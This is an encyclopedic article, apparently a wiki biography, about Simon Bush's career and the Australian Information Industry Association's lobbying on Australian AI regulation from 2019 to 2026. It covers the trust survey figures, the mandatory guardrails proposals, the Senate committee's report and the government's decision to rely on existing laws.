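# Simon Bush, chief executive of the Australian Information Industry Association from 2022 to 2025

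## Career and appointment as chief executive

Simon Bush is an Australian government relations specialist who was chief executive of the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA) from 16 September 2022 until the end of July 2025. The AIIA is a not-for-profit membership body that lobbies governments on behalf of technology companies. Bush joined it in September 2019 as head of policy and advocacy, after about fifteen years running the trade association of Australia's home video distributors. Since leaving the AIIA, he has worked for the software company ServiceNow.

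### The association and its members

According to the AIIA's own history, Bill Wells, then managing director of the computer maker Sperry Univac, founded the association in 1978 so that Australian computing firms could form common views. It was first called the Australian Computer Equipment Suppliers' Association. It became a company in July 1981 with 21 members, and the chief executives of nine of them formed the first board. It took its present name in January 1985, by which time the industry had spread well beyond equipment. IDM's *The AIIA Turns 30* (2008) reported that the association had 23 founding members and, thirty years later, almost 500 member companies.

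Any technology organisation in Australia can join the AIIA. Its members include multinational vendors, local software firms, telecommunications and data centre companies, consultancies, startups, universities and government agencies. The AIIA says 87% of its members are small and medium Australian businesses, but each counts as one member regardless of size, so the figure is a poor guide to which members have influence. InnovationAus, a technology policy news outlet, has described the AIIA as "vendor-led".

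The AIIA also claims to represent a "significant portion" of a technology workforce of more than 900,000 people. Business View Oceania's *Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA)* (2023) put the number at over 750,000 workers, or roughly five in six if the two figures describe the same workforce at about the same time. Both should be read with some care because the AIIA counts everyone its member companies employ. Those employees may attend events and take part in programs, but the members are the employers, and the AIIA's policy positions are theirs. In 2008 IDM reported that members employed a little over 100,000 Australians. New members alone would hardly explain the rise to 750,000, and larger employers or a broader way of counting probably account for much of it.

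### Posts before the AIIA

Bush studied political science to honours level at the Australian National University and the University of California, San Diego, according to *Simon Bush*, a biography published by WITSA, an international federation of technology associations. His first notable post was in the 1990s, as a senior policy adviser to a federal cabinet minister whom his published biographies do not name.

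Bush worked at the consulting firm Accenture from 2000 to 2003. In 2019 InnovationAus called him a director there, and in 2022 it gave his title as "corporate affairs director". WITSA describes the job only as "a senior management role".

In 2003 he founded Bush-Consulting, which advised organisations on dealing with government. The firm was on the federal register of lobbyists, according to its own description in ZoomInfo's *Bush Consulting*. Inside Small Business' *Simon Bush* lists Google, Telstra, Huawei and Verizon Business among his consulting clients. According to WITSA, he also helped clients win large contracts and shape government policy and procurement, so he already knew government purchasing well when he came to represent the technology industry.

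The dates make it reasonably clear that the consultancy overlapped for at least several years with his longest post, at what became the Australian Home Entertainment Distributors Association (AHEDA), although biographies treat the two as successive or leave the order vague. The film writer Maddox quoted Bush as the association's chief executive in *The Video Industry in Australia 2003*. Maddox was writing in about April or May 2004, because the last *Lord of the Rings* film had still been in cinemas in late March and was due on DVD in late May. Bush signed a submission to parliament under the same title in October 2005. Two years later, as managing director of Bush-Consulting, he chaired the media conference at which Google launched its website for the 2007 federal election.

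Sources differ slightly on how long Bush spent at AHEDA. Ron Gauci, the AIIA chief executive who hired him, said 16 years in ChannelNews' *Oz Digital Advocacy Body Shuffle Management*, while Inside Small Business gives 15. Counting back from September 2019 puts his start in 2003 or 2004, and the Maddox article is consistent with either year. The association's name changes may explain part of the confusion. According to AHEDA's *Submission by the Australian Home Entertainment Distributors Association* (2020), it began in 1983 as the Video Industry Distributors Association, became the Australian Visual Software Distributors Association (AVSDA) when it took in computer games, and adopted the AHEDA name on 1 February 2011. Bush was chief executive under the last two names.

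The submission he signed in 2005 is a good example of his work there. It went to a parliamentary committee reviewing exceptions to the law on technological protection measures, the digital locks that copyright owners put on discs and files. AVSDA (2005) argued that the proposed exceptions were too broad and premature, and asked for evidence of specific uses that needed them. It opposed any exception for region coding, which stops a disc sold in one part of the world from playing on equipment sold in another. Eight days before the submission, the High Court had ruled in a case about Sony's PlayStation that a lock qualified for protection only if it physically prevented copyright infringement, and that a general deterrent was not enough. AVSDA asked parliament to strengthen the law by widening the definition to cover devices that controlled access to a work, a change its members stood to gain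 from. It cited Australia's free trade agreement with the United States in support.

It is hard to judge how much Bush achieved for the film distributors. By 2017 Australia was blocking piracy websites, and Digital TV News' *Australian home video consumption benefits from drop in piracy* (2017) quoted him welcoming an apparent link between less piracy and more legitimate viewing, though he said it was "early days". AHEDA achieved less on film classification. It backed two reviews, in 2011 and 2012, that recommended a common set of ratings for cinema, disc, television and online services. In February 2020 AHEDA wrote that ministers from both major parties supported the idea, but the reforms had still not happened.

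### Head of policy, 2019 to 2022

The AIIA had been without a senior policy adviser for months when Bush arrived. Kishwar Rahman had resigned in April 2019 after less than a year, which left the association unrepresented in Canberra during that year's federal election campaign and the first 100 days of the new Morrison government. The AIIA was meanwhile moving its headquarters to Melbourne under a deal with the Victorian government, but Bush worked full-time from Canberra. InnovationAus called him head of policy and advocacy, while ChannelNews gave the title of the same job as general manager of policy and advocacy.

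A week into the role, Bush told InnovationAus how he thought lobbying should work. In late 2018 parliament had passed a law allowing police and intelligence agencies to require technology companies to help them access encrypted communications, and a crackdown on social media companies had followed in early 2019. Both had raised doubts about whether the industry had any real influence in Canberra.

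"You can't just fly into Canberra once a quarter," Bush said, and expect one meeting to be enough. He argued that a lobbyist who is there all the time builds trust with both sides of politics and with the departments and agencies that draft the laws. Lobbyists who are trusted hear about proposals early, ideally before they are public, so industry can comment while the wording is still open. The resulting legislation should then have few or no "unintended consequences", a phrase he used repeatedly. He attributed the industry's recent troubles to drafting and a lack of consultation.

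Bush's theory of how laws go wrong is convenient for a lobbyist. If the harm in a law is unintended, an industry group can seek changes without opposing the law's purpose, and ministers can accept them without backing down. The theory is less useful when a government understands what a measure will cost companies and wants it anyway, a case Bush did not address in the interview. He was also describing what he planned to do and did not yet have results.

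Bush also said that responsibility for technology policy was scattered across several ministers and departments, and that the departments did not necessarily talk to one another, so industry would have to make the connections itself and present a united front. He wanted policymakers to understand the size of the sector, which he put at $122 billion, or 6.6% of GDP, with 720,000 workers and a need for another 100,000 trained people within five years. He nevertheless praised the government of the day, saying he had never seen one so interested in technology policy, with the probable exception of Malcolm Turnbull's.

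The AIIA's call for a minister for the digital economy follows from the complaint about scattered responsibility. InnovationAus credited Bush with an influential part in that recommendation. Australia had a similar post in 2008, when Senator Stephen Conroy was Minister for Broadband, Communications and the Digital Economy.

Bush also sat on government advisory committees on digital health, procurement, skills and cyber security, according to a WITSA biography written while he was chief executive. The Org's *Simon Bush* lists the only seat that can be identified by name, on the Council for Connected Care, a federal health body. A later biography from his next employer adds artificial intelligence, but does not name the committee or date the appointment. Such seats are close to what Bush had asked for in 2019, since they bring an industry representative into the discussion before a government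 has settled its position. They do not show that the government took the advice.

### Selection in 2022

Bush joined the AIIA as head of policy in September 2019. In August 2022, the association announced that Gauci, its chief executive, would leave the following month after almost four years, and that Bush would take over on 16 September. The Org's biography wrongly dates Bush's time as chief executive from September 2019.

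The AIIA's board chose Bush, the association's chief lobbyist, after what its chair, Robert Hillard, called a "thorough and exhaustive process". Hillard said he was proud to have found the new leader within the association. He cited Bush's experience with government, his ability to engage members and the policy reforms he had helped to secure since 2019. Hillard also said that membership had more than doubled in under four years under Bush's predecessor, Gauci. Bush spoke of building on the AIIA's legacy and did not signal a change in direction.

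### Departure and succession

In June 2025 the AIIA announced that Bush would leave at the end of July for "another senior role in the IT industry", Brookes reported in *AIIA chief Simon Bush steps down*. Bush had been chief executive for a little under three years. According to Brookes, he spent his tenure pressing federal and state governments to adopt bolder technology policy and make better use of their purchasing power. AI and digital infrastructure became central to his tenure, and at times he vocally criticised the Albanese government for not setting aside dedicated funding.

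Angela Fox, by then the AIIA's chair, said Bush was leaving "a stronger, more respected and resilient organisation". She said he had been a key part of its policy advocacy, events, iAwards (the association's annual innovation prizes) and international delegations, and that these had led to membership growth. Bush called the AIIA's advocacy on AI and cyber security "both important and influential". Terrapinn's *Simon Bush* (2025), a conference biography from that April, went further and credited him with driving major policy reforms in AI and other fields. A chair's farewell and a speaker's biography are unlikely to be critical. In the remarks that Brookes quoted, neither Fox nor Bush named a specific law or budget decision that the AIIA had changed.

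Bush gave his farewell address at an iAwards ceremony in Sydney on his last day, according to Everingham in *The Gig Guide*. The AIIA had promised a competitive search but had not yet announced a successor.

The AIIA, which represents several hundred companies, did not name Bush's new employer in June. A speaker biography on ServiceNow's website, *Simon Bush*, gives his title as Senior Director, Government Affairs and Public Policy. ServiceNow is an American company whose software helps large organisations, including public agencies, manage their internal work. The description fits the role the AIIA referred to, but the biography has no start date, so it does not fully confirm that this was the same job.

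Elizabeth Whitelock succeeded Bush at the AIIA, first as interim chief executive. The AIIA (2025) announced Whitelock's permanent appointment on 15 December 2025, four and a half months after Bush's last day. Fox praised Whitelock's "strategic clarity", and the association presented the choice as continuity. Whitelock spoke of giving members, large and small, the right policy settings and of speeding up technology adoption.

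## From voluntary frameworks to support for regulation, 2019 to January 2024

### AI policy before 2023

The AIIA already favoured voluntary principles for AI before Bush joined. It explained why in a March 2019 press release, *Digital skills shortages and R&D tax incentives remain obstacles to Artificial Intelligence*. Gauci, then chief executive, wanted the government to assess existing rules carefully before creating new ones and preferred "a principles-based approach" to a regulatory one.

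AIIA members had made a submission to the Australian Human Rights Commission ten days earlier, and the release repeated its main points. The AIIA wanted government to build on existing laws and oversight bodies, base AI principles and standards on the industry's experience, and encourage training in skills such as ethics and data analytics. It worried that over-regulation would limit innovation. It also wanted a more effective tax incentive for research and development.

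Bush was head of policy during two federal consultations on AI. The government released a discussion paper for a national AI Action Plan on 29 October 2020 (Gilbert + Tobin, 2020). The plan was meant to coordinate government policy and follow up a 2019 AI Ethics Framework, as Sadler reported in *Govt seeks input on looming AI action plan*. The second consultation, on the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Positioning Australia as a leader in digital economy regulation* (2022), ran from 17 March to 20 May 2022 and covered how regulation could support the responsible use of AI and automated decision making. It is unclear whether the AIIA made a submission to either.

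In a January 2024 release, republished by KBI.Media as *AIIA Supports Government's Risk Based Framework to AI Regulation*, the AIIA claimed that since 2017, five years before Bush became chief executive, it had been asking for government-led AI principles, funding for the industry and a national strategy. Its 2019 release supports only part of this claim, because in it the AIIA asked for principles and tax support but not a national strategy, and wanted the principles to build on the industry's own. The 2019 release also doesn't show that the advocacy began in 2017, so that date relies on the AIIA's own account.

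### The "Navigating AI" papers

Bush became chief executive about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the end of that year the AIIA was working on a guide to AI with the professional services firm KPMG, according to KPMG's *Navigating AI* (2023), a summary of the events that followed the guide's launch.

In March 2023, the AIIA and KPMG published a guide to regulation and good practice in Australia and overseas, along with a checklist for businesses (Bushell-Embling, *AIIA publishes navigating AI report*, 2023). The guide, *Navigating AI* (Grandy, Joshi and colleagues), names five authors, including KPMG partner Dean Grandy but not Bush. Bush's role was to promote the work. The AIIA billed him alongside Grandy for an event in Melbourne, and he sat on the Canberra panel with a researcher from CSIRO, the national science agency, and a corporate affairs director from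 Microsoft.

The checklist covers six areas: organisational alignment, ethics, law, data, algorithms and security. KPMG and the University of Queensland had developed these as a framework for trustworthy AI, and the checklist applies them to organisations that develop, buy or use AI, according to iTnews' *How governments and businesses can build trust in and realise the potential*. The practical steps listed on KPMG's *Navigating AI* web page are to set up a governance framework, make one senior executive responsible for it, keep track of AI systems and their uses, respond to reports, train staff and routinely audit algorithms. All of this was voluntary. KPMG had a commercial interest because it sells advice on managing AI.

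The papers recommended that organisations take the lead in designing and using AI in an informed and transparent way, and that governments adopt AI and provide tools and frameworks for its use in government. Bush told Bushell-Embling that Australia needed to "kickstart the confident adoption of AI" to reach a forecast gain of $315 billion by 2028. On this view, good governance was mainly a way to make organisations comfortable with using AI.

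The guide was more critical of existing law than its support for self-regulation might suggest. KPMG and the AIIA wrote that existing laws might make someone liable for harm caused by AI, but "do not proactively ensure" that people design and use it safely. They also called the existing rules "inherently inflexible" and an impediment to AI development, particularly in government. The obvious remedy for the first problem is to add duties that apply before harm occurs, but the remedy for the second could be fewer rules. The passage therefore left the AIIA free to argue for either, and the association later gave more weight to the protection that existing laws already offered.

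### The trust figures

Low public trust was central to the AIIA's argument for guardrails. In its January 2024 release, the association cited the guide as finding that only 34% of Australians were willing to trust AI and that 71% believed the government should create guardrails. The trust figure comes from *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 17 countries. University of Queensland researchers led the work, with funding from an Australian government grant and KPMG's Chair in Trust.

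The 34% figure is accurate, although the other 66% includes people who were unsure. The 71% figure does not match the Australian results, in which 70% thought AI regulation was necessary. When asked who should regulate AI, 72% agreed with regulation by government or existing regulators, and the same share agreed with a dedicated AI regulator. The only 71% in the published Australian findings is the share who thought AI's impact on society was uncertain and unpredictable. The AIIA may have used a figure for all 17 countries or confused two results. The discrepancy is small, and the survey shows strong support for regulation.

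Other results were less helpful to an association that wanted companies to govern much of their own AI use. Only 35% of Australians thought current laws and safeguards were enough to make AI safe. 37% had little or no confidence in technology companies to develop and govern AI in the public's best interests, and 41% had little or none in commercial organisations. Between 79% and 81% had moderate or high confidence in universities, international research organisations and the defence forces. If the aim is public trust, these results support outside regulation more than self-regulation.

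The survey probably predates ChatGPT. According to a note on the Brazilian results, the researchers collected their data before Brazil's October 2022 election. The AIIA was therefore using attitudes to AI from before generative AI transformed the debate.

KPMG's summary of the 2023 events shows a similar tension between regulation and adoption. KPMG wrote that participants recognised a need for regulation, partly because technology firms were not always transparent enough. It also wrote that government's posture should not be "predominantly regulatory or policing in nature". KPMG did not attribute either view to Bush.

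### The June 2023 statement

The federal government began a consultation called Safe and Responsible AI in Australia on 1 June 2023, as Floreani noted in *Submission* (2023), a post for the campaign group Digital Rights Watch. In its discussion paper, the government sought views on whether Australia needed further regulation and whether it should ban some high-risk applications, according to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons (2023). A central issue was whether to pass a dedicated AI law or rely on general laws, such as those on privacy, copyright and consumer rights.

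Four days later, GovTech Review reported Bush's position in *AIIA urges industry and government collaboration on AI* (2023). He accepted that generative AI posed "regulatory and social challenges" but warned that strict regulation would stifle innovation if government wrote it without industry. The AIIA was worried about a hasty response while the technology was still immature and its uses poorly understood.

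Bush thought that "self-applied frameworks can be effective" for many existing uses of AI, and gave transport and health as examples. These are surprising choices, since faulty systems in either sector can injure people, though both sectors also have safety rules that apply whether or not a product contains AI. Bush did not explain how to tell which uses needed more than self-regulation.

Bush also called for "flexible guardrails" that government and industry would develop together as the technology changed. Flexibility helps when a technology is moving quickly, because a detailed law can go out of date before it takes effect, but companies also need to know what the rules require of them. Bush did not say whether these guardrails would be binding, who would enforce them or how often they might change. His wording was compatible with either a voluntary code or legislation.

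His most concrete proposal was an AI register, set up by the government to provide transparency and "dispel bias or harm" where AI was in use. A register could help people find out that AI had played a part in a decision, which they usually need to know before they can challenge it. But its value depends on who has to register and what they have to disclose. Bush specified neither, and it is not clear whether he meant to include private systems as well as government ones. A compulsory register covering businesses would have gone well beyond self-regulation, but his condition that it must not create "roadblocks for industry growth" suggests he had something lighter in mind.

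The AIIA wanted Australia to align its rules with those of like-minded countries. It named AUKUS, a security partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States, and the Quad, which brings Australia together with the United States, Japan and India. In June 2023 the European Union (EU) was well on the way to a comprehensive AI law, but none of Australia's partners in these two groups had one, so aligning with them would have put little pressure on Australia to legislate.

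The AIIA was already involved in the government's work. It sat on an advisory council of the National AI Centre's Responsible AI Network, and it had attended a roundtable on generative AI hosted by Ed Husic, the industry and science minister, where it raised the need for more guidelines on AI adoption. Bush had argued for this sort of early access when he became head of policy in 2019.

### The government's interim response

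The government published its interim response to the consultation on 17 January 2024. It had received more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The government concluded that current regulation did not fully address the risks of AI. Submissions had called for further guardrails for legitimate but high-risk uses and for unforeseen risks from the most powerful models.

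The response separated uses of AI by risk. The government wanted AI in high-risk settings to be safe and reliable, while low-risk uses could continue "largely unimpeded". For high-risk settings it proposed measures of three kinds:

- Testing would check a product's safety.
- Transparency would make it clear when someone was using AI.
- Accountability could include training for developers and deployers, certification, and clearer expectations about who was responsible.

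The government was still considering whether to make these measures mandatory, either by changing existing laws or by introducing new AI-specific ones, and planned an expert advisory group to develop the options, according to iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI*. The government's immediate steps were a voluntary AI safety standard and voluntary labelling and watermarking of AI-generated material. David Coleman, the opposition's communications spokesman, called the response "a vanilla booklet" and complained that it had no timetable.

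The AIIA welcomed the framework, which left low-risk uses mostly alone and so met much of the association's request, made throughout 2023, for rules that would not stifle innovation. The government had not yet defined high-risk AI, and the AIIA said it looked forward to working with the government on that definition and on the guardrails. Its support committed it to fairly little at this stage, since no company yet faced a new legal duty. Kate Pounder, chief executive of the Tech Council, another industry body, also responded favourably, saying that clarity about the government's approach would help businesses plan.

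Still, this was a real change from 2019, when the AIIA had preferred principles to regulation. It now accepted a regulatory framework for high-risk AI and cited public demand for guardrails as a reason for one. The government's shift probably explains part of the change, because once ministers were considering mandatory rules, an industry group had more to gain from helping to write them than from opposing them outright.

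In the AIIA's release, Bush said industry would see AI regulation as a success if it built "societal trust in the adoption and use of AI" and also fostered investment and growth in the Australian AI sector. He added that the country needed significant funding for the AI industry and for skills.

Neither test directly measures whether regulation prevents harm, although the AIIA listed protection from harm among the framework's goals elsewhere in the release. Preventing harm should build trust, but a good publicity campaign might also raise trust without making any system safer, and trust might fall for a time if a regulator exposes dangerous products. Trust has also been slow to change. In the 2025 edition of the survey, 36% of Australians were willing to trust AI, only two points more than before, although half were using it regularly, according to HRD's *Australia lags in trust despite AI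 growing use* (2025). People evidently do not need to trust AI to start using it, which somewhat weakens the case for treating trust as a condition of adoption.

The AIIA's warning that Australia must not become "a regulatory AI island" followed from the growth test. Much of the investment in AI was taking place overseas, and the association feared that unusual local rules would keep some of it out of Australia and make it harder for Australian AI companies to expand abroad. This is a reasonable concern for a small market. A global vendor may decide that a separate Australian version of its product is not worth the cost, and an Australian startup that faces different rules at home and abroad has to pay to comply with both.

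But the argument applies to any rules that differ from other countries' rules, including lighter ones, so a country with light AI rules can also be an island if large markets regulate heavily. KPMG, the AIIA's partner on the 2023 papers, applied that reasoning in the later consultation on mandatory guardrails and reached a conclusion the AIIA would reject. It supported an AI-specific Act closely aligned with the EU's, partly because many Australian businesses with clients, suppliers or data in Europe already had to comply with the European law.

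## Support for mandatory guardrails and the conditions attached

### The September 2024 proposals

On 5 September 2024 the government set out how mandatory guardrails might work, having said in January only that it was considering them. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) proposed ten duties for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI:

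1. Set up and publish an accountability process, covering governance, staff capability and legal compliance.
2. Run a process for finding and reducing risks.
3. Protect AI systems, and manage the quality and origin of their data.
4. Test models before release and monitor systems in use.
5. Make sure that people can oversee a system and intervene.
6. Tell users about AI-enabled decisions, AI-generated content and any direct dealings with AI.
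7. Give affected people a way to challenge outcomes.
8. Share information about data, models and systems with other organisations in the supply chain.
9. Keep records that allow outsiders to check compliance.
10. Carry out a conformity assessment, which certifies compliance with the other guardrails, before release and periodically afterwards.

Most of these duties would apply before anyone was harmed, addressing the gap in existing law that KPMG and the AIIA had pointed out in 2023. The department added that many existing laws apply to the businesses that use AI rather than those that build it.

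The guardrails would cover any AI with a high-risk use. An organisation would decide whether a use was high-risk by considering how severe and widespread the possible harm might be to people's human rights, health, safety and legal position, to groups, and to the economy, society, environment and rule of law. Software that decided whether a job applicant was suitable would count as high-risk, while software that filled in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not.

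The guardrails would also cover general-purpose AI (GPAI), meaning models with many uses, such as large language models. The department argued that nobody can foresee everything such a model might do, and that by the time a danger is clear it may be too late to prevent it. One passage limited the category to "advanced, highly-capable" models, but a later one proposed covering all GPAI, and the department asked for views on whether that was right.

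The guardrails could become law in three ways. Under Option 1, the government would write them into existing laws one by one, which would suit regulators but could leave sectors with different rules. Option 2 was a framework law that would define high-risk AI and the guardrails once. Its provisions would have force only where other laws referred to them, and existing regulators would enforce them. Option 3 was a standalone AI Act with its own enforceable duties and an independent regulator. It could reach developers outside existing regulators' powers but might duplicate other laws.

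### Bush's call for speed

The AIIA (2024) responded the same day with a press release urging the government to have the guardrails in place before the next federal election. Bush asked the government to "move as quickly as possible to enact the mandatory guardrails" and give industry certainty. The AIIA repeated its argument that guardrails would build trust and so encourage adoption, and Bush added that slow economic growth made this urgent.

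The election deadline was ambitious. In *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*, Husic said the guardrails would take some time to implement and that the government would choose a legal route after four weeks of consultation. Reporters asked him twice about timing, but he did not give a date.

The AIIA also described itself as "an active participant" in the temporary expert group that had advised the department, but the published membership does not show that it had a seat. *New artificial intelligence expert group* (Husic, 2024) named twelve appointees, most of them academics, and listed none with a role at the AIIA. The association may have met the group or sent it material, since the department also consulted industry while preparing its proposals, but the release gave no details.

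### The October submission

Four weeks later Bush signed a much more guarded document, the AIIA's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024). In September the AIIA had been pleased with the proposal for "a clear definition" of high-risk settings, but it now found the principles behind that definition "too ambiguous". The release had gone out on the morning of the government's announcement, so the AIIA may not yet have consulted its members on the detail.

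In its submission, the AIIA also stressed the importance of "avoiding a rush into legislation". This is compatible with the urgency expressed in September if the AIIA wanted a short law quickly and the details later. But it also asked the department to map developers and deployers across the supply chain, simulate the effect of the proposals and learn from an industry trial. Doing all this and still legislating before the May 2025 election would have been very hard.

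The AIIA's main complaint was that the department had not said whether a use of AI became high-risk by meeting one principle, several or all of them. If one was enough, the broad principles on human rights and on society could catch harmless uses. The department had said to consider the principles "as a whole", which does not really settle the question. The AIIA proposed counting a use as high-risk only when it posed a clear and imminent threat of harm. A short, regularly reviewed list of uses would make the test more predictable, and developers would have a way to dispute a listing.

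An imminent-harm test works well for a machine that might injure someone but less well for discrimination, because biased hiring software can do harm gradually, over thousands of applications, without posing an imminent threat to any one person. Husic had used hiring as his example to explain high-risk AI. In May, the AIIA's *Submission to the Select Committee on adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also signed by Bush, had likewise named recruitment, targeted job advertising and the safety systems of critical infrastructure as high-risk.

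The October list included none of these. Its four entries were manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring to refuse services, predictive policing based solely on profiling, and emotion recognition used to punish workers or students. The AIIA offered them as examples, so it had not strictly withdrawn its earlier view, but it also wanted the list to stay short. It called the list a "blacklist" in one place and "high-risk use cases" in another, so it was unclear whether the AIIA wanted to ban these uses or only regulate them.

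The AIIA opposed treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk by default. It argued that risk depends on use, and that heavy rules at an early stage would burden harmless products such as customer service chatbots and small language models. It also wanted to exempt AI used for cyber security, arguing that defenders need it to keep up with attackers, and cited similar principles in Colorado's AI law and the EU's AI Act. The case for cyber defence is reasonable, but a blanket exemption could be too wide, because a security tool that monitors staff or locks customers out of their accounts can also affect people's rights.

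The AIIA asked the government not to require third-party audits, and to let capable companies show compliance through their own processes. It said there were no agreed professional standards for AI auditors and no body to enforce them, so compulsory audits could delay products without making them safer. The department had not proposed compulsory outside audits. It had said that developers, third parties or government bodies might carry out the conformity assessments, and that who did so might change as expertise grew.

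In May the AIIA had advised businesses to audit their algorithms routinely with "independent external auditors". It could consistently recommend audits and oppose making them compulsory, but if auditors were too scarce and unregulated for the law to rely on, businesses following the May advice would have faced the same problem. The shortage is also a better reason to phase in a requirement than to rule one out.

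The AIIA objected to disclosing training data. It argued that the information was commercially valuable and would not show a deployer whether a model worked for a particular purpose, and that testing the model's outputs was a better way to find out. The second point is sound for judging performance, but the Department of Industry, Science and Resources also wanted to know whether developers had obtained data legally and kept child abuse material out of it, and output tests are a poor way to check that. The department's guardrail on sharing information through the supply chain already allowed for trade secrets.

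The AIIA thought the definitions of "developer" and "deployer" overlapped. A deployer was anyone who supplied or used an AI system to provide a product or service, which the AIIA feared might include end users. A developer was anyone who built, trained, adapted or combined models, so a business whose outputs helped to train a model might become one unintentionally. The department had acknowledged the difficulty and asked for help. The AIIA preferred to divide responsibility through contracts in the short term, and later to have separate duties for those who build models, those who build applications and those who deploy them.

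The AIIA proposed regulatory sandboxes, in which small businesses could test products in real conditions without first meeting every rule, and government would learn from the results. It approved of the requirement in the EU's AI Act that member states set up sandboxes, although it opposed copying the Act as a whole.

### A customer service chatbot under each proposal

Suppose a telephone company builds a chatbot to answer questions about bills. The company pays for access to a large language model that runs on its developer's computers.

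Under the government's proposal the model is GPAI, so its developer would have duties however the telephone company used it. The developer would have to manage foreseeable risks, test the model for dangerous capabilities, document its data, complete a conformity assessment and explain the model's limits to the telephone company.

The telephone company's duties are less clear. As a deployer, it might have to tell customers they were dealing with AI, monitor the chatbot, handle complaints, keep records and report failures to the developer. The department had not settled how far these duties would apply to low-risk uses of GPAI. If the company adapted the model using its own customer records, it might also count as a developer.

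Under the AIIA's proposal, guardrail duties depend only on how the AI is used. Answering billing questions poses no clear and imminent threat and is not on the list, so neither company would have guardrail duties for this chatbot. Consumer and privacy law would still apply.

The telephone company might later let the chatbot decide which customers to disconnect for late payment. The government would probably treat this as high-risk, because it affects access to an essential service. It might not meet the AIIA's test, since losing a phone line is a serious harm but not obviously an imminent danger.

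The AIIA's point about proportion was fair for the simple billing chatbot. The department replied that even benign-looking chatbots can be harmful, citing a report that a Belgian man had taken his own life in 2023 after a chatbot encouraged him. That case is very different from a billing enquiry, but the same model can power very different products. The model's developer is also much better placed than a telephone company to find and fix its faults. If developers had no duties by default, more of the checking would fall to deployers, including the small businesses that the AIIA wanted to protect from compliance costs.

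### Option 2 and the case against an EU-style Act

The AIIA supported Option 2 provided it stayed narrow and did not expand into Option 3. It wanted a framework of principles and outcomes "rather than explicit legislation", with the details set in technical standards, which are easier to update than an Act. It also asked for an effective regulatory body or mechanism.

This was a rather thin version of Option 2, which the department described as legislation in itself. The department warned that Option 2 would take time because agencies would have to coordinate changes to many laws. Option 3 would also take time because the government would need to create or choose a regulator.

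The AIIA argued against Option 3 largely by criticising the EU's AI Act, as it had done at greater length in May. It objected first to the Act's definition of AI, which covers systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. The AIIA argued that this was vague enough to include the auto-sum function in an Excel spreadsheet. In May it had acknowledged that an explanatory passage in the Act was meant to exclude such software, though it thought some ambiguity remained. By October it was saying that the definition meant the law had to regulate auto-sum. The Australian proposals used almost the same definition for all three options, so the objection is no reason to prefer Option 2 to Option 3.

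The second objection was to the Act's threshold for the most powerful GPAI models. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and applies stricter rules, if its training took more than 10^25 calculations in total. In May the AIIA wrongly described this threshold as a number of calculations per second, which is a measure of computer speed.

The error does not undermine the AIIA's main point, that computing power is an imperfect guide to risk. Small models can also be biased or give false information, and better methods may produce powerful models with less computing power. But the EU also has duties for GPAI models below the threshold. And if small models can be dangerous, that supports the Australian government's proposal to cover more models at least as much as it supports covering fewer. The AIIA was also less concerned about thresholds elsewhere. It said its members supported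 President Biden's executive order on AI, which, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, required reports on GPAI models above certain capability thresholds.

The third objection, overlap with existing law, was stronger. Australia's laws on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination already applied to AI, and it had just updated its criminal law to deal with sexual deepfakes. A new Act might duplicate or override these laws. But the department had modelled Option 3 more closely on a Canadian bill than on the EU's Act. The Canadian bill left out areas that other laws already regulated, such as medical devices, and an Australian Act could do the same. The AIIA's objection to "monolithic" legislation therefore did not apply to much of what the government was proposing.

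The AIIA also warned about changes to EU product liability law, under which a court may presume that a product was defective if it broke safety rules or was too complex for a claimant to prove the defect. These changes could well increase lawsuits, but they were a separate reform, and Australia could pass an AI Act without them.

### The Senate committee's recommendation

In November 2024 the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, which had received the AIIA's May submission, took the opposite position to the AIIA. Its report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), recommended a standalone law in line with Option 3. The main reason was that reforming one area at a time would let some rights and protections "fall through the cracks" and require parliament to keep revising many separate laws as the technology changed. A single Act would still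 allow targeted reforms. The committee accepted that this might cause some duplication, but thought that wider coverage and closer alignment with other countries were worth it.

The committee also recommended that the list of high-risk uses explicitly include GPAI, such as large language models. The AIIA had opposed labelling GPAI high-risk by default. The committee considered some visibility into training data necessary for understanding and correcting bias, and it criticised Meta, Google and Amazon for evading its questions about the data they used. The Human Rights Law Centre had told the committee that the EU's documentation rules were essential for public accountability.

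The committee was closer to the AIIA on how to define high-risk AI. It wanted to use principles together with a list of examples, which resembles the AIIA's hybrid proposal but without the imminent-harm test. The committee named the Law Council and the Tech Council among the supporters of this approach, so the resemblance is not evidence that the AIIA persuaded it.

### The government's return to existing laws

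The government did not legislate before the election. The safety chapter of its December 2025 National AI Plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, does not mention the ten guardrails. Instead, it makes established laws "the foundation" for dealing with AI risks and leaves existing regulators responsible for their own sectors. A new AI Safety Institute would test AI models and advise ministers and regulators. The government said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary, but set no test for deciding when it would be.

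The Australian Government (2026) took the same position in its formal response to the Senate committee in March 2026. It responded jointly to the recommendations for an AI Act, a definition of high-risk AI and the inclusion of GPAI, pointing to existing laws and continuing reforms. It gave the Safety Institute $29.8 million over four years and stated that the institute "will not be a regulator".

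This outcome is closest to Option 1, but without the commitment to write the guardrails into each law. It excluded the measures the AIIA had opposed in October, including a standalone Act and a default high-risk label for GPAI, but also the legislated guardrails Bush had called for in September. Neither government document attributes the decision to the AIIA, and Bush had left four months before the plan appeared. Several other organisations, including the Digital Industry Group and the Financial Services Council, had also urged the Senate committee to use existing laws.

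Some binding rules are still being added to those laws. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require organisations it covers to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests. A telephone company that let a chatbot disconnect customers would probably have to disclose this, but the rule would not require anyone to test the model first.

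## The campaign for AI adoption and public funding

While the government worked on its guardrails, Bush also pressed it to spend money on AI. He argued that Australian organisations were adopting AI too slowly, and that productivity and living standards would suffer. He thought the government had slowed adoption further by talking publicly for so long about how AI might harm people. The little money it did spend went to policy work, and none went to companies that could build AI in Australia.

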